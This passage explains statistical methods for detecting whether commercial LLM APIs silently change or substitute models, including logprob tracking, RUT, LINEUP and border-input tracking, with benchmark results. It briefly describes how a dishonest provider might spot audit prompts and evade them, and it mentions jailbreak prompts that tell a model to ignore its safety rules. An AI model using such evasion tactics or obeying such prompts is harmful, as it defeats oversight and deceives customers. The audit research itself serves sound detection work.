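The permutation test assumes that an unchanged API produces the same kind of noise in both periods. If the auditor sampled on quiet nights in June and at busy midday in July, the batch sizes would differ systematically, and the test could flag an unchanged API. Spreading the requests evenly over the day in both periods reduces this risk.

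### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a set of slightly altered models called TinyChange. They started with five open-weight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. They fine-tuned some variants for between 1 and 512 steps, with each step using a single conversation. They made others by setting a fraction of the weights to zero (pruning) or by adding random noise to all the weights.

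The researchers compared logprob tracking with two text-only methods. One was Model Equality Testing (MET), with its usual 25 prompts and 50-token replies. The other compared the models' accuracy on each of 100 abstract algebra questions from the MMLU exam. All three methods used ten samples per prompt from each model. For the logprob test, they mixed the prompts with random requests from other users' conversations to imitate the batching noise of real traffic.

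The test's performance is reported as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that comparing an original model with an altered one gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
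| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking clearly did better than MET, but its interval overlaps widely with that of the algebra questions, so the overall AUC is weak evidence that it detects more changes than they do. It is certainly cheaper, by a factor of more than 2,000 compared with the algebra questions and about 1,000 compared with MET. These figures assume that each prompt is sent once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A complete new test every hour would need 20 requests per prompt, making any of the methods cost 20 times as much. Logprob tracking would still cost under $3 a year.

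The method is also clearly better at detecting very small changes. Chauvin and colleagues set an AUC of 0.9 as the threshold for reliable detection. Logprob tracking reached it when only one weight in 1,024 had been set to zero, the smallest amount of pruning they tried. The algebra questions reached it when one weight in 16 had been set to zero, and MET when half had been. Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

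It did poorly on models fine-tuned with LoRA, as did the other two methods. LoRA takes less computation than full fine-tuning because it trains a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the weak result to the size of the changes. In the smallest Qwen model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as one full step. Missing such a small change hardly matters to customers. Both kinds of training also used the same low learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually set it much higher for LoRA, so commercial LoRA models may be easier to detect than those in the benchmark.

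TinyChange contains no quantized copies, which is a more important gap for substitution tests. Adding random noise to the weights resembles the rounding in quantization but isn't the same, so an AUC of 0.915 is weak evidence of how well the method detects an 8-bit copy. Cai and colleagues conclude that logprobs allow reliable detection of quantization, but their stability plots don't measure detection.

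The AUC also isn't comparable to the power that Gao and colleagues reported for MET. Power is measured at a fixed false-alarm rate, while the AUC averages over all thresholds. And many TinyChange variants are much closer to the original than the 4-bit copies that MET detected well.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

Because a request costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 commercial API endpoints from ten providers with hourly requests for more than four months in 2025. They collected over 1.7 million responses.

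They had no record of when the providers of these endpoints had actually changed something, so they set a much stricter rule than the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Every hour, they computed $S$ between two neighbouring windows of 24 samples, so that each covered about a full day of busy and quiet periods. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. A shift of 1.0 in logprob multiplies or divides a probability by 2.7, so this rule ignores most of the small changes that the method detected in the benchmark.

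It still found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Two were on free versions of models whose paid versions also changed, so there were probably at most 35 separate events. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change.

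All but three of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't explain the whole imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven providers, which mainly host open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. A company that hosts an open-weight model can change how it serves the model even though the downloadable weights stay the same.

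The data support the conclusion that abrupt, unexplained shifts in output are fairly common among hosts of open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues go further than the data support when they conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The number of flags is a poor estimate of how many changes took place, because the strict rule would have missed subtle ones, and it is an even poorer estimate of how many models were substituted.

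### New model or new serving software?

Logprob tracking produces one number, which measures how far the average logprobs have moved. New weights can move them, but so can a different GPU type or a new version of the serving software. A later paper by Chauvin and colleagues also lists compiler settings and routing errors that send requests to a misconfigured server. The test can't identify which of these caused a change.

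The size of the shift helps only a little in identifying its cause. Most of the engines that Pape and colleagues compared differed by less than 0.01 for the top token, while the monitoring rule required an average shift above 1.0. Even if less likely tokens vary several times as much, rounding alone probably didn't cause the 37 suspected changes. But a changed system prompt can also cause a large shift, and a one-token prompt is probably especially sensitive to it, because one extra token at the start doubles the prompt's length.

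A flagged change can be harmless. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens returned by an endpoint at the provider Chutes suddenly changed, but the probabilities attached to them stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. Other changes can be serious even though the weights are the same. In 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

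Chauvin and colleagues find it acceptable that the test doesn't diagnose the changes it detects, because any systematic change can affect research and applications that depend on the API. That is reasonable for a customer who wants a stable service. An auditor who suspects substitution can follow a flag with a more expensive identity test.

### Comparison with a local copy

An identity test on logprobs has a further difficulty. Write $\mu_i$ for the logprob that the claimed model would assign to token $i$ with exact arithmetic. The average over many requests is then $\mu_i + b_i$, where $b_i$ is the constant shift that comes from the hardware and serving software. When an auditor compares an API with its own past, the shift is the same on both sides and cancels out as long as the provider keeps the same set-up. When the auditor compares the API with a local copy, the difference between the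 averages is

$$\left(\mu_i + b_i^{\text{API}}\right) - \left(\mu_i + b_i^{\text{local}}\right) = b_i^{\text{API}} - b_i^{\text{local}}$$

This offset is generally not zero, even though both sides run the same model.

As with text-only tests, more queries make the problem worse. Suppose that individual logprobs have a standard deviation of 0.01 and that the offset is 0.005. With ten requests to each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0045, so the test will usually miss the offset. With 1,000 requests to each side, the standard error falls to about 0.00045. The offset is then about 11 times the standard error, and the test will almost certainly flag the honest provider. A permutation test does not prevent this, because the two sets of logprobs do have different distributions.

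Pape and colleagues measured benchmark scores that show how constant such offsets can be. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3 30B scored 45.45% in all twelve runs on Transformers and 41.41% in all twelve on another engine, SGLang, so more runs would not have closed the gap. Chauvin and colleagues ran the original and altered models on the same software, so their AUC of 0.915 on TinyChange does not account for these offsets. It applies to a change test on a stable server, and an identity test across different servers would probably do worse.

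An auditor could try to measure the offset in advance by running the claimed model on several engines, but must do this separately for each model. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, compared vLLM with Transformers on three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters at temperature 0. For the Llama and Gemma models, the average difference over 14 benchmark metrics was 0.001 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. For the Qwen model it was 0.025, and 10 of the 11 metrics they tested differed significantly. These are differences in benchmark scores, not logprobs, but they suggest that an auditor who found no offset for Llama and Gemma would be wrong to expect none for Qwen.

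The auditor usually doesn't know which engine the provider runs, either. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, including 51 commercial hosting platforms whose software is not public. A local copy can therefore only approximate an honest provider's set-up, and the test has to tolerate differences at least as large as the approximation error. It can then detect a quantized copy only if quantization changes the logprobs by more than that tolerance.

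The offset matters less when the auditor checks a reseller of a closed model against the developer's official API. If the reseller honestly forwards each request to that API, both sets of logprobs come from the developer's servers and should have the same average. The developer may still spread requests over several kinds of hardware, so the auditor should alternate between the reseller and the official API over the same hours.

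## What is gained by scoring the text under the claimed model?

When an API returns only text, an auditor with the claimed model's weights can still compute probabilities or token ranks for that text on a local copy. The provider can influence these numbers only through the text it returns. But they come from the claimed model, not from whichever model wrote the reply, so the auditor still has to collect many replies.

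Scoring lets the auditor learn something from a prompt sent to the API only once. Model Equality Testing (MET) needs at least two API replies to the same prompt, because it measures how well they agree. With scoring, the auditor can generate many local replies to a prompt and see where a single API reply's score falls among theirs.

Zhu and colleagues built their Rank-based Uniformity Test (RUT) on this idea. They take 100 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They send each prompt once to the API and 100 times to a local copy, with the temperature at 0.5 and replies capped at 30 tokens. The local copy then scores all 101 replies by their average log-rank:

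$$s(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln\left(\text{rank of } y_t\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and rank 1 is the most probable token at that position under the local copy. A reply in which every token has rank 1 scores 0, and replies with less expected tokens score higher. The logarithm keeps one unlikely token from dominating the average. In a 30-token reply, a token of rank 5,000 would add 167 to an average of plain ranks but adds only 0.28 to the average log-rank.

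### One percentile by hand

Take the prompt "The sea today is" again, with three-token replies and only five local replies instead of 100.

| Reply | Token ranks | Average log-rank |
|---|---|---|
| API: dark and calm | 2, 1, 3 | 0.597 |
| Local: cold and grey | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Local: cold and deep | 1, 1, 2 | 0.231 |
| Local: cold but grey | 1, 2, 1 | 0.231 |
| Local: dark yet grey | 2, 3, 1 | 0.597 |
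| Local: blue and deep | 3, 1, 3 | 0.732 |

The API's score is (ln 2 + ln 1 + ln 3)/3 = 0.597. Three local scores are lower and one is equal. RUT turns this into a percentile:

$$r = \frac{a + U\,b}{m}$$

where $a$ is the number of lower local scores, $b$ the number of equal ones, $m$ the number of local replies, and $U$ a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If $U$ comes out as 0.4, the percentile is (3 + 0.4 × 1)/5 = 0.68. Ties are common in practice, since many short replies at a low temperature consist almost entirely of top choices.

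A percentile of 0.68 is unremarkable. The test depends on how the percentiles from many prompts are spread.

### Why honest percentiles are uniform

If the provider is honest and uses the same settings, all six replies in the table come from the same distribution. The API's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the six, so over many prompts its percentiles are spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

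This argument works for any prompt and any score. It also explains why RUT pools percentiles instead of raw scores. A poem naturally contains more low-ranked tokens than the answer to a sum, so a high raw score may only reflect the prompt. A percentile compares the reply with other replies to the same prompt.

Strictly, the formula is only approximately uniform. Without ties it can give only the values 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, uses an exact version in a related test called LINEUP:

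$$u = \frac{a + U\,(b+1)}{m+1}$$

This version counts the API's reply among the ties, which changes the result in the example from 0.68 to 0.633. With 100 local replies, the two formulas differ by at most 0.01, which hardly matters. But with four local replies and no ties, the first formula would give a percentile of exactly 1 for a fifth of all honest replies.

To decide whether $n$ percentiles are too uneven, RUT sorts them and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

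$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

If the percentiles were perfectly evenly spaced, the $i$-th smallest would be $(i-0.5)/n$. Its actual value is $r_{(i)}$. With four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.023. If the other three prompts had given 0.85, 0.90 and 0.97 alongside the 0.68 above, the statistic would be 0.639. When a provider is honest, the statistic exceeds about 0.46 only 5% of the time (slightly less with so few prompts), so RUT would flag this provider.

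A substitute usually produces text to which the claimed model assigns lower probability, which pushes the percentiles towards 1. The statistic also rises if the percentiles cluster near 0, as they would if the provider sampled at a lower temperature than the auditor.

### What a single score discards

RUT reduces each reply to one number, and two very different models can produce the same distribution of that number. Suppose a model writes only two-word replies, and a substitute changes how often each appears.

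| Reply | Ranks under the claimed model | Score | Claimed model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold grey | 1, 1 | 0 | 36% | 36% |
| cold deep | 1, 2 | 0.347 | 24% | 48% |
| dark grey | 2, 1 | 0.347 | 24% | 0% |
| dark deep | 2, 2 | 0.693 | 16% | 16% |

Both models score 0 in 36% of replies, 0.347 in 48% and 0.693 in 16%, so RUT could never separate them on this prompt. MET could tell them apart because the substitute begins 84% of its replies with "cold", compared with 60% for the claimed model.

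MET can't distinguish two models that use each word equally often at each position but combine the words differently. RUT detects this difference easily. If the claimed model always follows "cold" with "deep", its local copy gives "grey" a tiny probability after "cold" and therefore a very high rank.

Pooling across prompts loses further information. If a substitute's replies scored too high on half of the prompts and too low on the other half, the two deviations could cancel. An ordinary substitute is unlikely to match the claimed model exactly by accident, but a provider that knows which score the auditor uses can work towards a match. Tian simulated a provider that generates eight replies with the substitute and returns the one that looks most like the claimed model under the auditor's score. Detection by LINEUP fell from 90% to 78%. When the auditor instead scored each reply by its average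 log-likelihood under the claimed model, detection stayed at 95%. Such a provider also has to generate eight times as much text, which reduces the savings from using a cheap model.

### Choosing the score

Because the percentiles of an honest provider are uniform under any score, the choice of score affects only which substitutions the test can detect. Zhu and colleagues compared five candidates:

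- the log-likelihood of the reply;
- the average rank of its tokens;
- the average log-rank;
- the entropy, which measures how uncertain the local copy was about the next token;
- the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank.

In each of 500 trials, they drew ten prompts, sampled 50 replies per prompt from the claimed model and 50 from an altered version, and computed how well each score separated the two sets. Log-rank separated them most consistently. They chose log-rank using the same three models, and largely the same alterations, on which they later measured RUT's power, so the results may slightly favor log-rank.

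If an auditor suspects a particular substitute, the most powerful score in theory is the log-likelihood ratio, $\log p_{\text{claimed}}(y) - \log p_{\text{substitute}}(y)$. Tian notes that this follows from a standard result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Log-rank and log-likelihood both leave out the substitute's probabilities. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the claimed model gave "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the substitute gave 0.583, 0.320 and 0.096. Under log-rank, "Melbourne" is the most suspicious answer because it ranks last. But the log-likelihood ratio is −0.07 for "Melbourne" and −0.27 for "Sydney", so "Sydney" is much stronger evidence of this substitute. To use the ratio, the auditor has to guess which model the substitute is and have a local copy of it as well as of the claimed model.

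The score also determines which harmless changes trigger a flag. When Tian tested LINEUP on open-weight models using the log-likelihood under the claimed model, LINEUP flagged a temperature change in every session. With a score from a classifier trained to recognise different models' writing, it flagged temperature changes, an added system prompt and 8-bit weights in at most 14% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% when nothing had changed. The likelihood suits an auditor who wants to verify the exact configuration, while the classifier suits one who only wants to know which model is answering and doesn't mind missing an 8-bit copy.

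### How much RUT detects

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a provider might send only some requests to a substitute model. They estimated the power at substitution rates from 0% to 100%, with 500 simulated audits per rate, and reported the area under the curve of power against substitution rate. This area is the average power if every rate is equally likely. It differs from the area under the ROC curve, which Chauvin and colleagues used for logprob tracking.

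A test that detects nothing still flags 5% of audits, so the area under its power curve is about 0.05. If power rose in a straight line from 5% with no substitution to 100% with full substitution, the area would be 0.525. An area close to 1 is hard to achieve because it requires high power even when the provider substitutes on few requests. If the provider substitutes on half of its requests, the percentiles deviate from uniform half as much as under full substitution. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, RUT then needs about four times as many prompts.

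The paper compares RUT with MET and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The KS test pools the log-rank scores from all prompts and measures the largest gap between the API's distribution and the local one.

| Substitute | RUT | MET | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
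| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

RUT did best on all three 4-bit copies, though its lead on Llama was very small. No test reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, and the 8-bit copy of Llama was barely detectable. Scoring text under the claimed model therefore did not make 8-bit copies reliably detectable, at least with 100 replies of 30 tokens.

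The comparison with MET is fair only in the number of API requests, 100 for each. RUT also used 10,000 local replies, while MET used 100, ten for each of its ten prompts. Zhu and colleagues also ran MET's character-by-character version, which is somewhat weaker than the token version. Part of RUT's lead probably comes from these choices.

The KS test is a cleaner comparison because it used the same replies and scores as RUT. Its area for 4-bit Gemma was only 0.017, so most of RUT's power there comes from ranking each reply against others to the same prompt. Scores vary so much between prompts that a small shift due to quantization is hard to detect in the pooled data. Pooling also explains why some KS areas are below 0.05. The KS test treats differences between prompts as random noise even though both samples of replies came from the same prompts, which makes it far too conservative.

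Hidden instructions were much easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues added one of three jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, to every request for Mistral and Gemma. RUT's areas ranged from 0.858 to 0.895, MET's from 0.753 to 0.816 and the KS test's from 0.854 to 0.873. A test would have an area of 0.89 if its power rose steadily and reached 100% once the provider altered about a quarter of the requests. These areas are far higher than for any quantized copy, even though the weights hadn't changed, so the size of a deviation is a poor indicator of whether the provider swapped the model. A milder system prompt would presumably have a smaller effect.

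RUT also did better than both other tests on fine-tuned copies. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama and Mistral on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers. RUT detected the change within the first of five passes over the data. They also replaced one model entirely with another, testing every pairing of five small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, and RUT again had the largest areas.

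### Live endpoints and the missing space

Zhu and colleagues then tried the tests on real providers. They used a copy of each model on an Nvidia A6000 chip as the reference and, as a control, ran the same model on their own A100 chip. The table gives the share of repeated audits in which each test flagged a difference.

| Model | Served by | RUT | MET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | own A100 | 0.094 | 0.142 |
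| Llama-3.2-3B | Nebius | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Novita | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Mistral-7B | own A100 | 0.058 | 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | Hugging Face | 0.188 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | own A100 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nebius | 0.312 | 0.432 |

RUT and MET disagreed sharply about Mistral at Hugging Face. The researchers found that this API dropped the space at the start of the reference replies. MET compares characters position by position, so one missing character at the start shifts every later one. Restoring the space lowered MET's share from 1.000 to 0.211. The missing space had barely affected RUT, probably because the local copy scores each token in context, so the omission mostly changes the first token's rank. An auditor using only MET would have accused the provider because of a formatting difference.

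The two Llama endpoints clearly differed from the reference, but nobody outside the companies knows why. Quantization, a system prompt or different sampling settings could produce the difference.

Zhu and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if more than half of the audits were flagged, so Gemma at Nebius passed. That cutoff is generous, since RUT flagged the endpoint in 31% of audits, about five times as often as the same model on the A100, which suggests a small but real difference. The controls weren't perfect either, since changing only the chip raised RUT's flag rate for Llama to 9.4%, nearly double the intended 5%.

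### What the auditor needs

RUT requires the claimed model's weights and a lot of local computation. An audit with 100 prompts generates and scores 10,000 local replies, or up to 300,000 tokens. A single A6000 is enough for the small models in the paper, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs several much more expensive chips. *API-TAIL* uses the local copy's probabilities to calculate how surprising a typical reply should be, so it doesn't have to generate local replies for each audit prompt. It can score 200 replies from models of around 30 billion parameters in two to eight minutes on one GPU.

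The auditor must also know the decoding settings, because the percentiles are uniform only if the local replies use the same temperature and sampling rules as the API. Zhu and colleagues found RUT more sensitive than MET and the KS test to changes in these settings. They regard this as an advantage, since a customer who requests a certain temperature can check that the provider applies it. When the provider doesn't disclose its settings, this sensitivity causes false alarms. In *API-TAIL*'s experiments, RUT lost all power against 10% substitution once its threshold allowed for a range of honest settings.

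For a closed model, the auditor can still use percentiles but cannot score the text under the claimed model. Tian's LINEUP gets its reference replies from the developer's official API and scores them with a text classifier. Tian tested it on simulated resellers that answer the first four turns of a conversation with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol and then switch to a cheaper model. With four reference replies per turn, LINEUP detected 81% of the switched conversations after four audited turns and flagged 5.6% of honest ones. The 16 reference requests cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The references had to be collected at about the same time as the audited replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days later, and the test flagged 3 of 24 honest Sonnet conversations.

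### Hiding the audit

Ordinary prompts make an audit harder for a dishonest provider to recognise. A provider that sees the same odd question 50 times, or a request to name a random number, can send it to the genuine model and use the substitute for everyone else. Tian trained a simple word-frequency classifier on several kinds of audit question, including questions about the model's identity and requests for random numbers. It flagged 98% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of real users' requests. Factual questions like those in KBF were harder to detect. The classifier missed all of them when given no examples and caught 40% when given one.

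RUT gives such a filter fewer signs of an audit, because every prompt is a real user's question and appears only once. MET would have to repeat each prompt, which a provider can detect without understanding the question. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a provider could spot their audits, for example by looking for patterns across prompts. WildChat is public, so a provider could check incoming requests against it. A hundred requests from one account, all with a temperature of 0.5 and a limit of 30 tokens, would also stand out. An auditor can avoid both problems by using unpublished prompts, spreading them over time and accounts, and requesting replies of normal length but scoring only the first 30 tokens. The longer replies cost more but look like ordinary use.

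## Why do log-probabilities need fewer queries, and can text catch up?

RUT collects 100 API replies of up to 30 tokens each. Logprob tracking needs ten one-token replies from each side and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. This gap is mainly due to noise. The token a server samples depends on chance as well as on the model, while a returned logprob varies only because of small numerical errors. A model with only two possible tokens is enough to calculate how much this difference in noise matters.

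### One prompt, two tokens

Suppose a prompt has two possible next tokens, "A" and "B", and the claimed model gives "A" probability $p$ at temperature 1. A substitute's logit for "A" is higher by a small amount $d$. As with rounding errors, this raises the probability of "A" by about $p(1-p)d$ and its logprob by about $(1-p)d$.

An auditor with only text must estimate $p$ from the share of replies that are "A". Each reply either is "A" or isn't, so a single reply has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An auditor with logprobs reads the value directly, with numerical noise of standard deviation $s$. Averaging $n$ replies divides either kind of noise by $\sqrt{n}$.

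Assume that the auditor knows the honest values exactly, looks for a shift in one direction, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. The shift then has to be 3.29 standard errors, 1.645 for each kind of error, so the number of queries is

$$n = \left(3.29 \times \frac{\text{noise per query}}{\text{shift}}\right)^2$$

The table shows the calculation for $p = 0.5$, $d = 0.05$ and $s = 0.02$. These values are illustrative and don't come from a particular API.

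| | Text | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Noise per query | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Noise divided by shift | 40 | 0.8 |
| Queries needed | about 17,300 | about 7 |

In general, the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{logprob}}} \approx \frac{1/\left(p(1-p)d^2\right)}{s^2/\left((1-p)^2d^2\right)} = \frac{1-p}{p\,s^2}$$

which is 2,500 in the example. The size of the change, $d$, cancels out. If the substitute were ten times closer to the claimed model, both tests would need 100 times as many queries, or about 1.7 million for text and 700 for logprobs.

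The ratio depends on the numerical noise $s$, rising to 10,000 if $s$ is 0.01 and falling to 625 if $s$ is 0.04. It also rises as "A" becomes less likely, because text rarely contains an unlikely token, while a logprob list can include it in every reply.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

An auditor usually has to estimate the honest values from reference replies. If the auditor collects equal numbers of replies from each side, both tests need twice as many per side as they would if the honest values were known, so the ratio between the two tests' sample sizes stays the same.

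The query count for the logprob test also assumes that noise is independent across requests. Seven requests sent within a few seconds may join similar batches on the same chip, so their noise may be correlated. If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average doubles, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 21%. Text tests are much less affected because the server makes a fresh random draw for each reply.

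The last assumption is that the provider's serving software causes no systematic offset. Suppose an honest provider's software raises the logprob of "A" by 0.01. The logprob test with seven queries would flag this provider about 37% of the time. The text test with 17,300 queries would flag it just as often, because the same offset raises the share of "A" replies by 0.005. In this example, the text test would flag the honest provider less often only if it used fewer queries, and then it would also miss the substitute more often.

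Real text tests are also more efficient than the example suggests, because they use many tokens from each reply. When Chauvin and colleagues compared logprob tracking with MET, a complete test took 20 requests with logprob tracking and 500 with MET, counting both sides. MET used 25 times as many requests and about 1,000 times as many tokens. It still missed small changes that logprob tracking detected, so the gap would be larger if both tests had to reach the same power.

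### Low temperature and near-ties

An auditor can make text much more sensitive by lowering the temperature on the right prompt. The server divides the logits by $T$ before it computes probabilities, so a logit change of $d$ has the effect of a change of $d/T$. The probability of "A" then shifts by about

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d}{T}$$

where $p$ is now its probability at temperature $T$. If the two tokens have equal logits, $p$ is 0.5 at every temperature above zero. At $T = 0.05$, the substitute in the example would raise the share of "A" from 50% to 73%. (The approximation gives 75%, because the shift is no longer small.) About 45 text queries are then enough, instead of 17,300.

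Without a near-tie, a low temperature makes a small change in the logits harder to detect. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" were 1 apart. At $T = 0.05$, the claimed model would answer "Sydney" about twice in a billion replies. Raising the logit of "Sydney" by 0.05 would increase that to about six in a billion, a difference no auditor could notice.

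Chauvin and colleagues use the term "border input" for a prompt on which two or more tokens tie for first place. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), finds these prompts for an endpoint and sends them again later to check whether the answers have changed.

They derive the sensitivity of border inputs for a small change to any of a model's weights. If $h$ is the direction of the change, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one sampled token is

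$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\, h^\top J^\top \Sigma\, J\, h$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each logit responds to each weight. Multiplying it by $h$ gives the change in every logit. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the sampled token, and $\Sigma/T^2$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much one sampled token reveals about the logits, and therefore how much of their change can be detected despite the randomness of sampling.

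When there are two tokens and one logit changes by $d$, the formula reduces to $p(1-p)d^2/T^2$. Dividing $3.29^2$ by this gives the same query count as the simpler calculation above.

As $T$ approaches zero, the ratio goes to zero if one token is clearly ahead and to infinity if two or more are tied for the lead. This holds for almost every direction of change, so the auditor doesn't need to know the weights or guess what the provider will alter. The analysis covers only the first token of a reply and treats replies as independent.

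The sensitivity is infinite only if the logits never fluctuate, and on a real server numerical noise limits it. In the two-token example, a noise of 0.02 in the logprob corresponds to 0.04 in the gap between the two logits. At $T = 0$, the server returns whichever token has the higher logit at that moment. If the noise is normally distributed, the server returns "A" 50% of the time before the change and 89% afterwards, so the auditor needs about 11 queries, close to the seven needed with logprobs. Text can therefore need almost as few queries as logprobs, but only on a prompt where the two top tokens are almost exactly tied, whereas logprob tracking works with almost any prompt.

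### Finding border inputs

Since logits are real numbers, exact ties should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues nevertheless found many, which they attribute to rounding and numerical noise on servers.

The search needs only text output. The auditor sends thousands of very short prompts, mostly single tokens, three times each at the lowest temperature, and asks for one token of output. Any prompt that produces different answers counts as a border input. The search misses some border inputs, since a prompt with two equally likely answers has a one-in-four chance of giving the same answer all three times, but the auditor can easily try more prompts.

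In a laboratory test on nine open-weight models, 20,000 candidates per model yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs. Finding each one took roughly 50 to 570 requests on average, depending on the model. The auditor then samples each chosen border input 50 times to record how often each answer occurs.

### Comparing the answers

The simplest rule flags a change if any token appears in only one of the two sets of answers, old or new. It suits border inputs because a small change typically breaks the tie and leaves only one token. Chauvin and colleagues prove that when a tie between two tokens is reduced to one of them, no test with the same number of samples can have much lower error rates than this rule.

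The rule needs more samples than the paper uses in practice, though. Each check takes three new samples from each of five border inputs, or 15 requests in total. If two answers are equally likely, three samples from an unchanged model will miss one of them a quarter of the time. A rule that raised an alarm whenever this happened on any of the five inputs would flag an unchanged model in about 76% of checks. Eight samples per input would reduce this to about 4%.

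Their experiments instead use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\hat p_a - \hat q_a\right|$$

If the 50 reference answers to a prompt are split evenly between "A" and "B", three new answers of "A" give a distance of 0.5, while two of "A" and one of "B" give 0.17. The test averages the distances over five prompts. With five such prompts, an unchanged model would reach an average of 0.5 only if each prompt gave the same answer all three times, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The average is therefore much more reliable than a rule that reacts to a single prompt. In the experiments, five prompts with ten samples each also worked better than one prompt with fifty.

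### How good is B3IT in the laboratory?

The abstract claims performance "on par with the best available grey-box approaches" (those that use logprobs) and a thirtyfold reduction in cost, each relative to a different baseline.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on a larger version of TinyChange, with nine models instead of five and a wider range of fine-tuning, pruning and random noise. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best text-only alternative, MET at a temperature of 0, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The thirtyfold saving is the ratio of $67 to $2.20, which compares two text-only tests and doesn't measure the cost of logprobs.

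In the results section, B3IT only "approaches" the performance of logprob tracking, which is a more cautious claim than the abstract's. For a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest in the benchmark, B3IT had an AUC of 0.87. This is good for a test that uses only 15 tokens, but it is just below the 0.9 that the same team had earlier set as its threshold for reliable detection.

The published cost of logprob tracking, $0.14 a year, covers only one request an hour, while the $2.20 for B3IT covers a full check of 15 requests. With ten new requests an hour, logprob tracking would cost about $1.40 a year, so B3IT would cost roughly one and a half times as much. This fits Chauvin's description of B3IT as "a bit more expensive" in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

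Both costs assume that a reply can be limited to one token. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting output limits below 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for requests sent directly to its own API. If every reply used all 16 tokens, B3IT's yearly cost would rise from $2.20 to about $26, and the cost of logprob tracking would rise by about the same factor.

The larger benchmark still contains no quantized copies. Rounding all the weights would probably break many ties, but the laboratory results don't show how reliably B3IT detects an 8-bit copy.

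### Results on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 93 commercial endpoints serving 64 models. With 1,000 candidates per endpoint at $T = 0$, they found at least one on 62% of the endpoints. Slightly higher temperatures raised the share to about 80%, but the additional inputs were further from a tie and so less sensitive. The remaining 18 endpoints returned only empty replies. Sixteen of them served reasoning models that produced no visible answer within a short output limit.

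A longer search found the five border inputs needed for monitoring on 54 of the endpoints. The researchers checked these endpoints once a day for 23 days. The search cost less than a cent per endpoint, and hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

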